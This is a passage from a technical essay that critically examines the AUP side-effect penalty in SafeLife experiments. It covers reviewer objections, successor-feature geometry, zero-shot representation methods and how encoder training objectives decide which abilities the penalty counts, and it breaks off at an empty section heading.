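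In most cases, however, adding features *increased* side effects. Each auxiliary agent trained for a million steps regardless of Z, the number of features, and the learning curves show that rewards with more features were harder to learn. Another reviewer raised the strong objection that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the extra features from the effect of poor Q-values. The result therefore doesn't establish that a single feature makes a better auxiliary goal than a mixture of many. To test that, someone would have to train each auxiliary agent until it stopped improving before comparing the penalties. The published curves aren't enough, because the rewards are on different scales and only the slopes of the curves are meaningful. The strength of the penalty may also have changed, because a readout of many features usually has a larger spread. A stronger penalty would normally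 reduce side effects, so it isn't an obvious explanation for the increase, but it would also magnify errors in the Q-values.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, since more rewards had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds. However, the sweep kept Z at 1 while varying the number of rewards, and the paper describes a single encoder shared by all of them, so every reward would be the same feature, multiplied at most by a different positive weight. Eight rewards would then give eight separately trained estimates of essentially one Q-function, whereas the gridworld agents had thirty different goals. Averaging wouldn't necessarily make the penalty more accurate, because the penalty takes absolute values first, which stops errors from canceling. If the experiment followed the written procedure, it didn't test whether several different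 goals would prevent more side effects than one. We also don't know why adding rewards made the results worse.

Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. An agent that never moves gets a perfect side effect score, so the score means little unless the reward is reported with it. The default of 0.1 was the smallest final value in the published sweep, so the sweep doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would have balanced reward and side effects better.

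The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much the main results can vary. With the default settings on append-still-easy, AUP earned 98 percent of PPO's reward in the sweep and had just over half of PPO's side effects. In the main experiment, with the same settings and task, it had only 27.8 percent of PPO's side effects. A reviewer noticed a mismatch between the two sets of results in the submitted version, and Turner and colleagues replied that the sweep had used only the last episode while the main charts showed a rolling average. The published sweep averages the last 100 episodes, but a large gap remains. The different random levels may explain much of it. The appendix plots each set of levels separately, and Turner and colleagues note that AUP's performance seems sensitive to which levels the agent gets. On this task, AUP probably reduces side effects by somewhere between a half and three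 quarters compared with PPO.

### The task's own reward, and longer training

A reviewer asked whether the task's own reward could serve as the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues tried it and replied that the agent's reward and side effects were about the same as PPO's. They explained that changes in the agent's ability to do the task didn't correlate with side effects.

This useful control suggests that a penalty for changing attainable utility doesn't protect the green cells merely by making the agent hesitant, since a penalty of the same form gave no protection when it used the task's reward. The auxiliary reward has to depend, directly or indirectly, on something that the damage changes. The task reward doesn't depend on the green cells, and an agent that destroys them can often fill the blue squares just as well afterwards. The encoder's output comes from the whole screen, so the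 green cells can affect it. But the reply describes the run in only two sentences and omits which tasks it covered, how many seeds it used and how large the penalty was compared with the usual one. A much smaller penalty might also have made no difference.

The same reviewer asked whether an agent might eventually learn to satisfy the single auxiliary reward while causing more damage. To check, Turner and colleagues continued three seeds from 5 million steps to 15 million. AUP's side effect score changed as follows:

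| Task | Change in AUP's side effects from 5M to 15M steps |
|---|---|
| append-still-easy | −24% |
| append-still | −53% |
| prune-still-easy | −12% |
| append-spawn | +17% |

They took this as evidence that AUP doesn't overfit, which seems right for the still tasks. Only the increase on append-spawn was in the direction the reviewer feared, and with three seeds it could easily be chance.

The reply gives no matching figures for PPO, so the decreases don't show that the penalty keeps getting more effective. Agents without any penalty can also become less destructive with more training. When Burden and colleagues trained PPO on their own append-still levels, its average side effect score fell by about a quarter, from 0.324 after 5 million steps to 0.241 after 10 million, and was 0.243 after 30 million. (These scores are shares of the green cells, so they aren't comparable with Turner and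 colleagues' points.) DQN showed no such drop, and Burden and colleagues saw no clear trend overall. Still, longer training alone could have reduced AUP's score by 24 percent.

### Why the penalty may have sped up learning

Wainwright and Eckersley had found that a side effect penalty almost always reduced the agent's performance on its task. Turner and colleagues accept that this may be true of the best possible policy, but say it need not be true of the policies that agents learn. Their AUP agents started at a disadvantage because they spent the first 1.1 million steps training the encoder and the auxiliary Q-function. In append-still-easy, PPO took about 2 million steps to level off. AUP had caught up with it by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps of training on the task, and had overtaken it by step 2.8 million.

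They hypothesize that the penalty acts as *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards or penalties to guide an agent as it learns. For example, an agent learning to fill blue squares might get a small reward for approaching one. Such shaping usually requires knowledge of the task, so it would be surprising if a feature that nobody chose for the task had the same effect.

AUP caught up with PPO while λ was still rising towards 0.1 and had reached only about 0.037. If the penalty caused the faster learning, it did so at little more than a third of its final weight. A mild penalty for disrupting things may help the agent keep what it has built, and the points that go with it, which would make it easier to learn which actions are worth taking. This is conjecture, and it fits append-still less well, since AUP fell behind PPO there even though there was also plenty to disrupt.

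In a note he later added to his post about the paper, Turner called it a misconception that reward functions specify goals. In his newer view, reward works more like a learning rate for each piece of experience, which determines how strongly training reinforces the behaviour that led to it. If that's correct, an effect on the speed of learning is less surprising, because a penalty only changes what training reinforces, but this doesn't explain why this particular penalty helped.

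A direct test would be to train agents with a penalty of the same average size but unrelated to the encoder. If they learned just as quickly, the content of the auxiliary reward wouldn't matter for shaping. Turner and colleagues report no such run, and they list shaping among their open questions.

### What the experiments leave open

Turner and colleagues evaluated their agents on the levels they had trained on. An agent that has practised the same eight levels for millions of steps might avoid damage partly by remembering a safe route. The encoder and the auxiliary Q-function were also trained on those levels, so the penalty was tested where it was most likely to be accurate. The sweep's runs with unlimited levels come closest to a test on new levels, because each of the last 100 episodes took place in a level the agent hadn't seen. AUP still did less damage than PPO in those runs, but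 they cover only the easiest of the append tasks.

The score counts only green cells. An agent that destroyed the spawners or jammed a crate into a corner could still score well, and no published figures show how often the AUP agents did either. This gap matters more for AUP than for a method aimed at green cells, because AUP is supposed to protect things nobody thought to list.

The four tasks also left out SafeLife's navigation levels, which would have tested the idea behind the penalty more directly. In these levels, the agent has to reach the exit by passing through either yellow patterns, which grow back, or green ones, which don't. Disturbing either has much the same effect at first. A penalty that responds to lasting changes should steer the agent through the yellow patterns, while a penalty based on the number of changed cells would not obviously do so. Turner and colleagues mention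 these levels as future work.

The paper doesn't compare AUP with its closest rival, a method that penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could have reached otherwise. When reviewers asked for this comparison, the researchers said the method wasn't remotely viable with billions of states, and that they knew of a team that had found even the append-still-easy task far too hard. They trained all their AUP agents with PPO, so it isn't known how well the penalty works with other algorithms.

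An agent that scores well at the end of training may still have caused damage earlier, because no penalty applies during the first 1.1 million steps and λ is still close to zero when the task agent begins to train. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot might already have done much of the damage by the time the penalty was large enough to affect its behavior.

One reviewer thought several of the main learning curves overlapped too much to say how much the improvement matters in practice. The charts show bands of one standard deviation around the averages, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for its percentages. The 18 runs on each task use only four sets of levels, and the levels visibly affect the results, so the runs provide less evidence than 18 independent runs would. The most enthusiastic reviewer called the paper ground-breaking but also described it, fairly,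 as a proof of concept.

### SafeLife research after 2020

No independent replication of the AUP results in SafeLife seems to have appeared since, and the researchers ran the original experiments only once.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) also used SafeLife in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects and a second to do the task, and penalized the second when its choices differed from what the first would have done. They evaluated it on 100 levels that the agents hadn't trained on, a stricter test than the one AUP had. But their safe agent learned from SafeLife's own side effect signal, and AUP is designed to work without one. They described the two approaches as complementary and didn't include AUP in their experiments.

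Later in 2020, Partnership on AI, the organization behind SafeLife, opened a public competition. Its announcement, *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, acknowledged that AI agents came nowhere near human players. The rules of the *SafeLife* benchmark would have dealt with some of the weaknesses above. Agents see each training level only once and then play 100 fixed test levels ten times each. The overall score out of 100 combines reward, speed and safety, and an agent that disrupts a tenth of the existing patterns loses 20 points. People with some practice score in the low to mid 90s. The rules also require any side effect penalty to apply to every type of cell. AUP's penalty does, because nobody tells the encoder which colours matter. The benchmark page mentions that AUP had been tried in SafeLife but gives no score for it. *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, a report from Weights & Biases,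 which hosted the competition, covers only baseline agents and lists AUP among the ideas to try next.

More recent research on side effects has largely turned to language models that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark that checks whether an agent that finished its task also changed something it wasn't authorized to change. AUP still appears in surveys of earlier work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to care for others, cites AUP as a method that protects the agent's own options and contrasts this with protecting the recipient of care.

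## Which abilities a given set of features counts

The definition of the penalty determines which abilities a learned feature can count, even when nobody chose what the feature represents, as with the single number the SafeLife encoder outputs. The agent is penalized for an action only if the action changes at least one auxiliary Q-value. *Counted power* means the changes in the agent's abilities that alter at least one of these Q-values. When every auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of features, research on reusing what an agent has learned on one task for another gives an exact description of counted power.

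### Feature totals

Let φ(s) be the list of Z numbers that the encoder outputs in state s, so that readout weights w give the reward w·φ(s). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. Each feature takes a series of values along the way, and we can add these up with the usual discounting:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s

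Here E is the average over chance. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call these totals *successor features*. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q^π_w(s, a) = w·ψ^π(s, a)

Barreto and colleagues mention a producer whose production line stays much the same while prices vary. The quantities of goods are the features and the prices are the weights, so when prices change, the producer can multiply the quantities by the new prices without needing new experience of production.

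Attainable utility assumes the best policy for the reward in question, so we take the maximum:

Q*_w(s, a) = max over π of w·ψ^π(s, a)

The AUP penalty for an action depends only on how two such maxima compare, one over the feature totals the agent can still achieve after the action and one over those it can achieve after the no-op.

### Three features, then two

Suppose the factory robot stands at a junction, one move away from the paint booth, the charger and a storeroom. Three features indicate whether it is at a working booth, at the charger or in the storeroom, each with the value 1 if so and 0 if not. The robot can wait, tip over the paint drum (which permanently disables the booth), or drop a pallet that permanently blocks the storeroom door. None of these actions moves the robot, so at step 2 it can reach any place that is still open. With γ = 0.9, staying there gives a discounted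 total of 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 for that place's feature.

| Action | Highest booth total | Highest charger total | Highest storeroom total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Tip the drum | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Block the storeroom | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

The robot can be in only one place at a time, so with positive weights its best plan is to go to the open place with the largest weight and stay there. If the weights are 0.9 for the booth, 0.4 for the charger and 0.6 for the storeroom, waiting leaves an attainable utility of 7.29. Tipping the drum lowers this to 4.86. Blocking the storeroom leaves it at 7.29, because the robot would have gone to the booth. A single readout therefore counts the loss of its best option but may miss the loss of any other.

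Averaging over many readouts fixes this. If weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest of three is 3/4 on average, and the largest of two is 2/3. Closing any one of the three places therefore adds a penalty of 8.1 × (3/4 − 2/3), or about 0.68, before multiplying by λ.

Now suppose the encoder outputs only the booth and charger features:

| Action | Average change with three features | Average change without the storeroom feature |
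|---|---|---|
| Tip the drum | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| Block the storeroom | 0.68 | 0 |

Blocking the storeroom now carries no penalty under any readout. Drawing a thousand readouts instead of one would bring the penalty for tipping the drum closer to its average, but blocking the storeroom would still carry no penalty. The penalty for tipping the drum has also doubled, because losing one of two counted options is a bigger loss than losing one of three.

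### When every readout gives a penalty of zero

A general rule explains the second table. Each policy's feature totals define a point in a space with Z dimensions. All the policies the agent could follow after an action give a set of points, and the *convex hull* of that set is the smallest region without dents that contains it. With two features, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

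A weighted sum has its highest value at a corner of the hull, so points inside never affect the maximum. If the clouds after an action and after the no-op have the same convex hull, the penalty is therefore zero for every w. If the hulls differ, some point of one lies outside the other, and some w gives that point a higher value than anything in the other hull, so the penalty is nonzero for that w. With exact Q-values and all possible weights, the penalty can thus count any change in the hull and no other change.

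Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, use the same geometry to train agents. They call the set of totals that are best for at least one choice of weights a *convex coverage set*, and they prove that an agent with policies for this set can act optimally for any weights in the range they consider. Such an agent can discard every other policy, but a penalty built from the same readouts also leaves those policies out, including ones that people might care about.

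For example, suppose a single feature can take any value from −1 to 1, and after an action the agent can hold it only at −1 or 1. The agent can no longer hold the feature at 0, but the highest and lowest totals it can reach are unchanged, so the penalty is zero. A reward for staying near 0 would reveal the loss, but it is not a weighted sum of features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes the restriction to such sums as a practical limitation of successor features in general.

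At the other extreme, we could use one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, as the gridworld experiments did. The totals are then discounted counts of visits to each state, and the weights can express any reward over states. An encoder's totals mix these counts, because each visit contributes the encoder's output for that state. If two states have the same features, the agent can swap visits to one for visits to the other without changing any total.

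With Z = 1, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest totals the agent can achieve. In a SafeLife level with billions of possible states, an action affects the penalty only by moving the ends of this interval. Adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't help, since all rewards with positive weights are maximized at the same end.

Such a penalty still prevented some side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that, as in the gridworlds, the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, a penalty based on one end of one interval could respond to a lot of damage. The choice of reward seems to matter, though, because AUP_proj, which uses random pixel weights, worked well on append-spawn but only slightly reduced side effects on the other tasks. The experiments don't identify what the encoder's feature depended on.

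### Raising a feature and lowering it

Another gap arises because the readout weights are never negative. The auxiliary rewards therefore favour only high feature values, and the arbitrary sign of a latent feature determines which direction counts as high. The consequences below are an inference from the published definitions. Turner and colleagues don't discuss them or report testing them.

Suppose the agent can currently hold the feature anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With the SafeLife settings of γ = 0.97 and λ = 0.1, the penalties for two permanent changes are:

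| Change in what the agent can hold | Penalty with the sign as trained | Penalty with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Lowest value rises from −0.5 to −0.2 | 0 | 0.97 |

If the feature happened to rise with the number of living cells on screen, the penalty would count losing the ability to fill the screen but not losing the ability to clear it. Reversing the feature's sign would reverse which loss counts. Each run trains its own encoder, so differences in sign could cause some of the variation between runs.

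The gap grows with the number of features. Positive weights cover half of all directions when Z is 1, a sixteenth when Z is 4, and about one in 65,000 when Z is 16. Allowing only positive weights also makes the condition for a zero penalty easier to meet, because the two hulls only have to match on their upper side instead of being identical. They match there if, for any totals the agent can achieve after either action, some mixture of the totals available after the other is at least as high in every feature.

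The gridworld rewards also lay between 0 and 1, but they didn't have this problem. Subtracting a constant from the reward in every state lowers every Q-value by the same amount, and the penalty depends only on differences between Q-values. For the penalty, random rewards between 0 and 1 are therefore equivalent to random rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, which favour and disfavour each state equally often. The Q-values shift equally because features that mark individual states add up to 1, so their discounted totals add up to 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) proves that the totals of all policies lie in an affine set, a flat surface that need not pass through zero, and this fixed sum is a simple example. Latent features don't generally add up to a constant, so a reward for low values is not a shifted version of a reward for high ones.

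Alegre and colleagues also allow only non-negative weights that add up to 1, and they say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are best. Rescaling justifies the sum of 1 but not the exclusion of negative weights. Excluding them is reasonable when each feature is something people want more of, such as efficiency or safety, but an increase in a latent feature isn't inherently desirable.

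Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ran a test close to the missing one, but with a separate random reward for every state. They trained the AUP agent with 20 auxiliary rewards in the Options and Damage gridworlds, and assumed that the designers revealed a different reward after ten steps. They then added what the agent had earned under that reward before the correction to the most it could still earn afterwards.

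| Reward revealed after ten steps | AUP's score minus the ordinary agent's, Options | Same, Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without the side effect | +472 | +495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |
| Average over 1,000 random rewards | +15.6 | +1.2 |

The AUP agent kept nearly all of its ability to pursue the opposite reward, and Turner and colleagues attribute the small deficits to the ten steps before the correction. On random rewards, AUP scored higher on 78 percent of them in Options but only 49 percent in Damage. Removing the absolute value from the penalty did not change the agent's behaviour before the correction in either level. Turner and colleagues left out SafeLife because it is far too large to compute the best possible values exactly, so nobody knows how an encoder-based penalty would do on a reward and its opposite.

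Drawing the weights from between −1 and 1 would remedy this. With a single feature, training a second Q-function on the negative of the encoder's output would be enough, though this would take another million steps. The penalty would then count changes at both ends of the interval.

### Goals over features and keeping options open

The choice of features also affects Turner's more general argument that most goals favour keeping options open. He has extended the argument from rewards over states to rewards over features.

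In one example, an agent can go left and end up on a triangle, or go right and end up on either a circle or a star. Its reward depends only on the shape. If we assign any three weights to the shapes in every possible order, going right is at least as good as going left in at least two thirds of the cases, because two of the three shapes are on the right. The argument holds only if somebody might plausibly specify these reordered goals and the features match the symmetry between the options.

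If the features are coordinates instead, the argument can fail. Suppose the left path ends at (−1, −1) and the right path at (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates doesn't turn one endpoint into the other. The agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative, regardless of how many options each path offers. An AUP penalty with weights drawn from between 0 and 1 would penalize the agent for walling off the right path but not the left.

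### When the features only roughly fit the true goal

Designers care about the penalty because they may have given the agent the wrong task and want it to be able to do the right one later. In the same 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues model this as a game in which the agent learns the true reward only after a delay. They prove that the agent's best behaviour before the correction trades off the reward the designers are expected to want against POWER averaged over the rewards they might want. The penalty should therefore preserve the attainable utility of the true reward, whether or not that reward is a weighted sum of the features.

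Suppose that some weights w and a constant c come within ε of the true reward in every state:

|R_true(s) − w·φ(s) − c| ≤ ε

Along any path, the two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so their discounted totals differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). The same limit applies to the best policy's value. We use it once for the action and once for the no-op, and the constant cancels:

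|change in Q*_true| ≤ |change in Q*_w| + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The last term is slack, meaning the loss of true attainable utility that could occur with no change at all in the feature reward. For a true reward between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.97, the whole range of possible values is 1/(1 − 0.97) = 33.3, and the slack is 66.7ε:

| Largest error ε | Slack | Share of the value range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 2% |
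| 0.05 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 100% |

Guessing 1/2 in every state achieves an error of 0.5 without any features. The bound guarantees nothing at that error, because its slack is a fraction 2ε of the value range, which is the whole range when ε = 0.5. This is true for every γ.

The storeroom example shows that the slack can reflect real losses. The encoder without the storeroom feature gives the same output at the junction and inside the storeroom, so any weighting of its features gives both places the same value. If the true reward is 1 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere, the error is therefore at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows an unpenalized loss of up to 10, and blocking the door causes a loss of 8.1.

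The bound also requires the fit's error to be small in every state, including rare ones, so a good average fit isn't enough. And w has to be the readout that matches the true reward, which the designers don't know. If the closest readout in the auxiliary set has weights v, a similar calculation adds 2φ_max‖w − v‖/(1 − γ) to the slack, where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list and ‖w − v‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Barreto and colleagues prove a closely related bound for an agent that uses policies learned on similar tasks to perform a new one.

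Their experiments suggest that learned features can fit tasks well when they are trained to do so. In one, an agent moved through four rooms collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, and the rewards for three classes of object changed 250 times, each time to random values between −1 and 1. The agent learned its features from data gathered during the first 20 tasks, and it seemed to reach good performance sooner than an agent whose features matched the rewards exactly. But those 20 tasks came from the same family as the later ones, while the SafeLife encoder was trained without any reward. The weights in the four-room tasks could also be positive or negative.

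### Representations meant to serve every reward

Features that work for every reward would close these gaps. Finding them is an aim of *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without a reward and must then perform well on whatever reward it receives.

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) considers *low-rank* dynamics, in which the probability of moving to each next state is a weighted sum of a few functions of that next state. Using those functions as features gives optimal policies for any reward. An AUP penalty with the same features and weights of both signs could count every ability. SafeLife is a poor candidate for this approach because when nothing is random, as in its still tasks, writing the dynamics exactly as such a sum takes one feature for every state that can follow another.

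*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed a more ambitious method, *forward–backward representations*. It trains two networks, F and B, whose outputs are lists of d numbers. After training, the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) should match the discounted time the agent will spend taking action a′ in state s′ if it first takes a in s and then follows the policy selected by the list z, relative to how often the pair (s′, a′) occurs in the training data. That policy always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. For a new reward r, the program averages r times B over the data to obtain z. If training was perfect, F(s, a, z)·z is the exact optimal Q-function for r.

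This would suit AUP because a single pair of networks could supply attainable utilities for any number of auxiliary rewards, without another million training steps for each. But the lists have to be long. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists when d is larger than the number of state-action pairs. With a billion SafeLife states and nine actions, that means more than nine billion numbers per list. They used about 100 for navigation.

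With shorter lists, the method misses some rewards entirely. If a reward is uncorrelated with every output of B, then z = 0 and the estimated Q-values are zero for every action, so a penalty built on them would also be zero. When training is imperfect, Touati and Ollivier bound the resulting policy's shortfall by 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where ε is the average error in the predicted visits. At γ = 0.97 and with rewards of at most 1, the bound is 100ε, so it covers the whole value range once the error reaches a third.

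B can also be trained on only a chosen part of the state. An experiment in the video game Ms. Pac-Man used the agent's position, so the method covered every reward that depends only on position, including rewards that are not weighted sums of the coordinates. This would solve the problem of holding a feature steady at 0. It still leaves out any reward that depends on something else, such as whether a particular dot remains uneaten.

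Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, doubt that the method achieves its aim in practice. They prove that in a finite world d must be at least the number of state-action pairs, and that with any smaller d there are rewards for which the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large. They also trained the method in a world with only three states and three actions. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the predicted visits was still about 0.04, and the policies differed from the optimal ones. Part of the difficulty is that the policies depend on F, while F has to predict what those policies will do.

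Their alternative, *one-step forward–backward*, avoids this circularity by predicting visits only for the policy that collected the data. In the same small world, its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, it estimates what a fixed policy would earn, while AUP needs an estimate of the most the agent could earn. With a fixed policy there is no maximum to take, so a readout and its negative give the same penalty. Using this method in AUP would therefore remove the problem with signs, but the penalty would no longer measure what the agent is able to do.

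Performance also varied widely with the type of reward. The one-step version scored higher than the original in eight of ten domains of simulated robot control. For a four-legged robot, it scored 645 and the original scored 246. On a cube-moving task, it scored only 3, while another method, HILP, scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that rewards for reaching a single goal give their method too little information.

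Other representations specialize in those rewards. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal state by how long it takes to reach from every other state. They prove that this description is enough to reach any goal optimally and that, under their assumptions, it leaves out noise the agent can't influence. In practice, they compress it into a short list of learned numbers, which improved goal-reaching across 20 robotic tasks. In an AUP penalty, such a representation would cover the ability to reach particular states, but the proof doesn't extend to rewards that trade off several conditions over time.

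If no short list of features can serve every reward exactly, the remaining option is to find the list that does best on average. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives such features for three families of tasks: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few scattered rewards. The best features are the same for all three, even though the tasks need not be weighted sums of them. The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, a common assumption when agents learn from recorded data. An impact penalty must handle agents that depart far from ordinary behaviour in pursuit of a goal, so these features may not be the best ones for AUP.

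## How the encoder's training decides what is kept

An encoder reduces a screen to a few numbers, so it has to drop most of what the screen contains, and the penalty can't count abilities that affect only what the encoder drops. What the encoder keeps depends on the loss it minimizes in training and on the frames it learns from. In SafeLife, the encoder learned to reconstruct frames gathered by taking random actions, but researchers train encoders in many other ways.

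Researchers usually train encoders to produce features that help an agent perform tasks. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a good representation as compact, informative enough for learning a good policy, and unaffected by noise and distractions. A side effect often counts as a distraction in this sense, which is a problem for AUP. SafeLife's task reward doesn't depend on the green cells, so features that leave them out could be excellent for the task but useless for the penalty.

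Published work has tested only reconstruction and random projection inside an AUP penalty. For the other methods in this table, the last column is inferred from how the loss works.

| Training method | What the loss rewards | What the features can omit | Abilities a penalty would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the pixels | Small or faint things | Changing large or high-contrast parts of the screen |
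| Random projection | Nothing (there is no training) | Differences that happen to cancel out | Changing a weighted total of all pixels |
| Contrastive learning | Telling related frames from unrelated ones | Anything not needed to tell them apart | Reaching recognizably different situations |
| Self-prediction | Predicting hidden or later features | Unpredictable detail | Changing things that develop in a regular way |
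| Inverse dynamics | Identifying the action between two frames | Whatever actions don't change at once | Moving, and changing things within reach |
| Reward-based learning | Predicting rewards or choosing good actions | Whatever doesn't affect the task | Doing the current task |
| Large-scale pretraining | One of the above, on a huge collection of images or video | Distinctions that are rare in the collection | Changing the kinds of things the collection often shows |

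### Reconstruction and small objects

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so an encoder lowers it most by describing things that vary over many pixels or by large amounts. Suppose a shrunken SafeLife screen has one pixel per cell, and only two things vary between frames. A background of 200 cells has brightness 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Independently of this, a block of four cells is present half the time, with brightness 1, and absent the other half, with brightness 0. A decoder that knows neither fact does best to guess each pixel's average, and its squared errors are then:

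background: 200 × 0.1² = 2

block: 4 × 0.5² = 1

Encoding the background reduces reconstruction error twice as much as encoding the block. A linear autoencoder with one feature would use it entirely for the background, so the penalty would not count losing the ability to keep the block. The CB-VAE isn't linear and measures error differently, so it might fit some information about both into one number, but the same trade-off applies.

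In Atari games, small details such as the ball in Pong or Breakout are often critical to an agent's decisions, but a typical variational autoencoder produces blurry pictures that don't capture them, according to *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in models that rebuild camera images from a few numbers, where capacity spent on the background degrades the reconstruction of the few regions that affect the controller. *TaskSense* (2026) raises the concern that performance drops substantially when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the picture.

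All three propose focusing the model on what the task needs. The Atari work gives extra weight to pixels that strongly influence the agent's policy. The work on camera images weights pixels by how the controller responds when they are covered, and TaskSense filters the image before encoding it. In an AUP penalty, this could easily make matters worse. A policy for filling blue squares is unlikely to respond much to green cells, so the weights would steer the encoder away from the patterns the penalty is supposed to protect.

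According to *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018), an autoencoder can also achieve a low error by producing an average-looking picture. Each SafeLife run normally used only eight levels, so the decoder could memorize the fixed parts of each one. The encoder would then only need to convey which level it was, where the agent stood and what had changed. If a green pattern was intact in nearly every frame, leaving it out of the encoding would hardly raise the loss. Breaking the pattern might still alter the encoder's output, because the network receives those pixels and wasn't trained to ignore them, but the size and direction of the change would be largely accidental.

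The encoder may be more likely to keep side effects in SafeLife than in photographs, because a disturbed SafeLife pattern can spread across many cells, while a broken vase remains a small part of a photograph of a room.

### Random weights on every pixel

Large objects dominate the total under a random projection, even though it isn't designed to favour them. The pixel weights lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. In the example above, the block therefore adds about 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the auxiliary reward when it is present, and the lighter background adds about 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 20. At γ = 0.97 and the λ of 0.001 that Turner and colleagues list for AUP_proj, the agent is penalised about 0.065 for permanently losing the ability to have the block and 0.65 for permanently losing the lighter background.

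The projection therefore counts both losses, while the linear autoencoder counts only one. But a penalty of 0.065 is tiny compared with the three points for filling a blue square, and errors in the Q-function could easily hide it. This may partly explain why AUP_proj did no better than PPO on prune-still-easy. It doesn't explain why AUP_proj roughly halved the side effects on append-spawn, unless damage there tended to change the brightness of much more of the screen, which nobody has measured.

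### Telling frames apart and predicting features

Contrastive learning trains the encoder without a decoder. The network receives a frame, a related frame (often one from a moment later) and a batch of unrelated frames, and must produce features that identify the related one. These features can encode anything that the related pair shares and the unrelated frames lack. In a SafeLife run with eight levels, recognizing the level rules out about seven eighths of the unrelated frames, and recognizing the agent's surroundings rules out most of the rest. Once the features do this reliably, also encoding whether one particular pattern is intact does little to help identify the related frame.

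Some methods create the related frame by altering the original, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, which trains the network to ignore those alterations. If a method changes colours at random, the network may give green and red cells similar features, and the penalty would have trouble distinguishing the ability to preserve green cells from the ability to preserve red ones.

In self-predictive learning, the network predicts the features of a hidden part of its input, not the pixels. Supporters, including Yann LeCun, expect this to discard unpredictable detail. For AUP, this would be useful in levels with spawners, whose random yellow cells add noise to an auxiliary reward. It would be less useful if the unpredictable detail were also important.

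Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained two identical encoders of about 4.9 million parameters, one by reconstruction and the other by prediction. Both learned from the same 300,000 short clips of a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers then froze the encoders and fitted *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of the features that estimate a known quantity. A probe's R² is the share of that quantity's variation that it explains.

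| Test | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Walker's body orientations, height and velocities (average R²) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Action the walker took (R²) | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Error in predicting the next features | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Growth in error when predictions build on each other | 8.0 times | 6.5 times |

Linear probes are relevant to AUP because an auxiliary reward is also a weighted sum of features, so if no probe can recover a quantity, no readout can reward it accurately. On this evidence, reconstruction kept much more of the physical state, even though the walker filled a fairly small part of the frame. This is consistent with the worry about small objects, because the loss depends on how much each thing varies, and probably little else in those frames did.

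Prediction also had a problem with small objects. Kosova and Croce first hid about 90 percent of each frame, as earlier work had done, and training became unstable. They suspect that this often hid most of the walker and left too little to predict from. Training succeeded after they hid only about half of each frame and shifted the frames so that the walker wasn't always in the centre.

The predictive encoder responded less to random noise in the image, which could make an auxiliary Q-function easier to learn. But its features depended heavily on earlier frames. Encoding the same two frames after different earlier ones changed the features about 90 percent as much as moving on to the next two frames did. For the reconstruction encoder, the figure was roughly 10 percent or less. In an AUP penalty built on the predictive features, the auxiliary reward would therefore depend partly on how the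 agent reached a state, whereas the SafeLife auxiliary reward depended only on the current screen.

The study covers one environment and small networks, so it doesn't settle which objective is better in general. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) warns against treating whole families of objectives as good or bad, and tests autoencoders that are also trained to predict their own later features. Combining reconstruction and prediction in this way might suit AUP, since the reconstruction loss would discourage the network from dropping large parts of the scene that are hard to predict.

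### What the agent's own actions change

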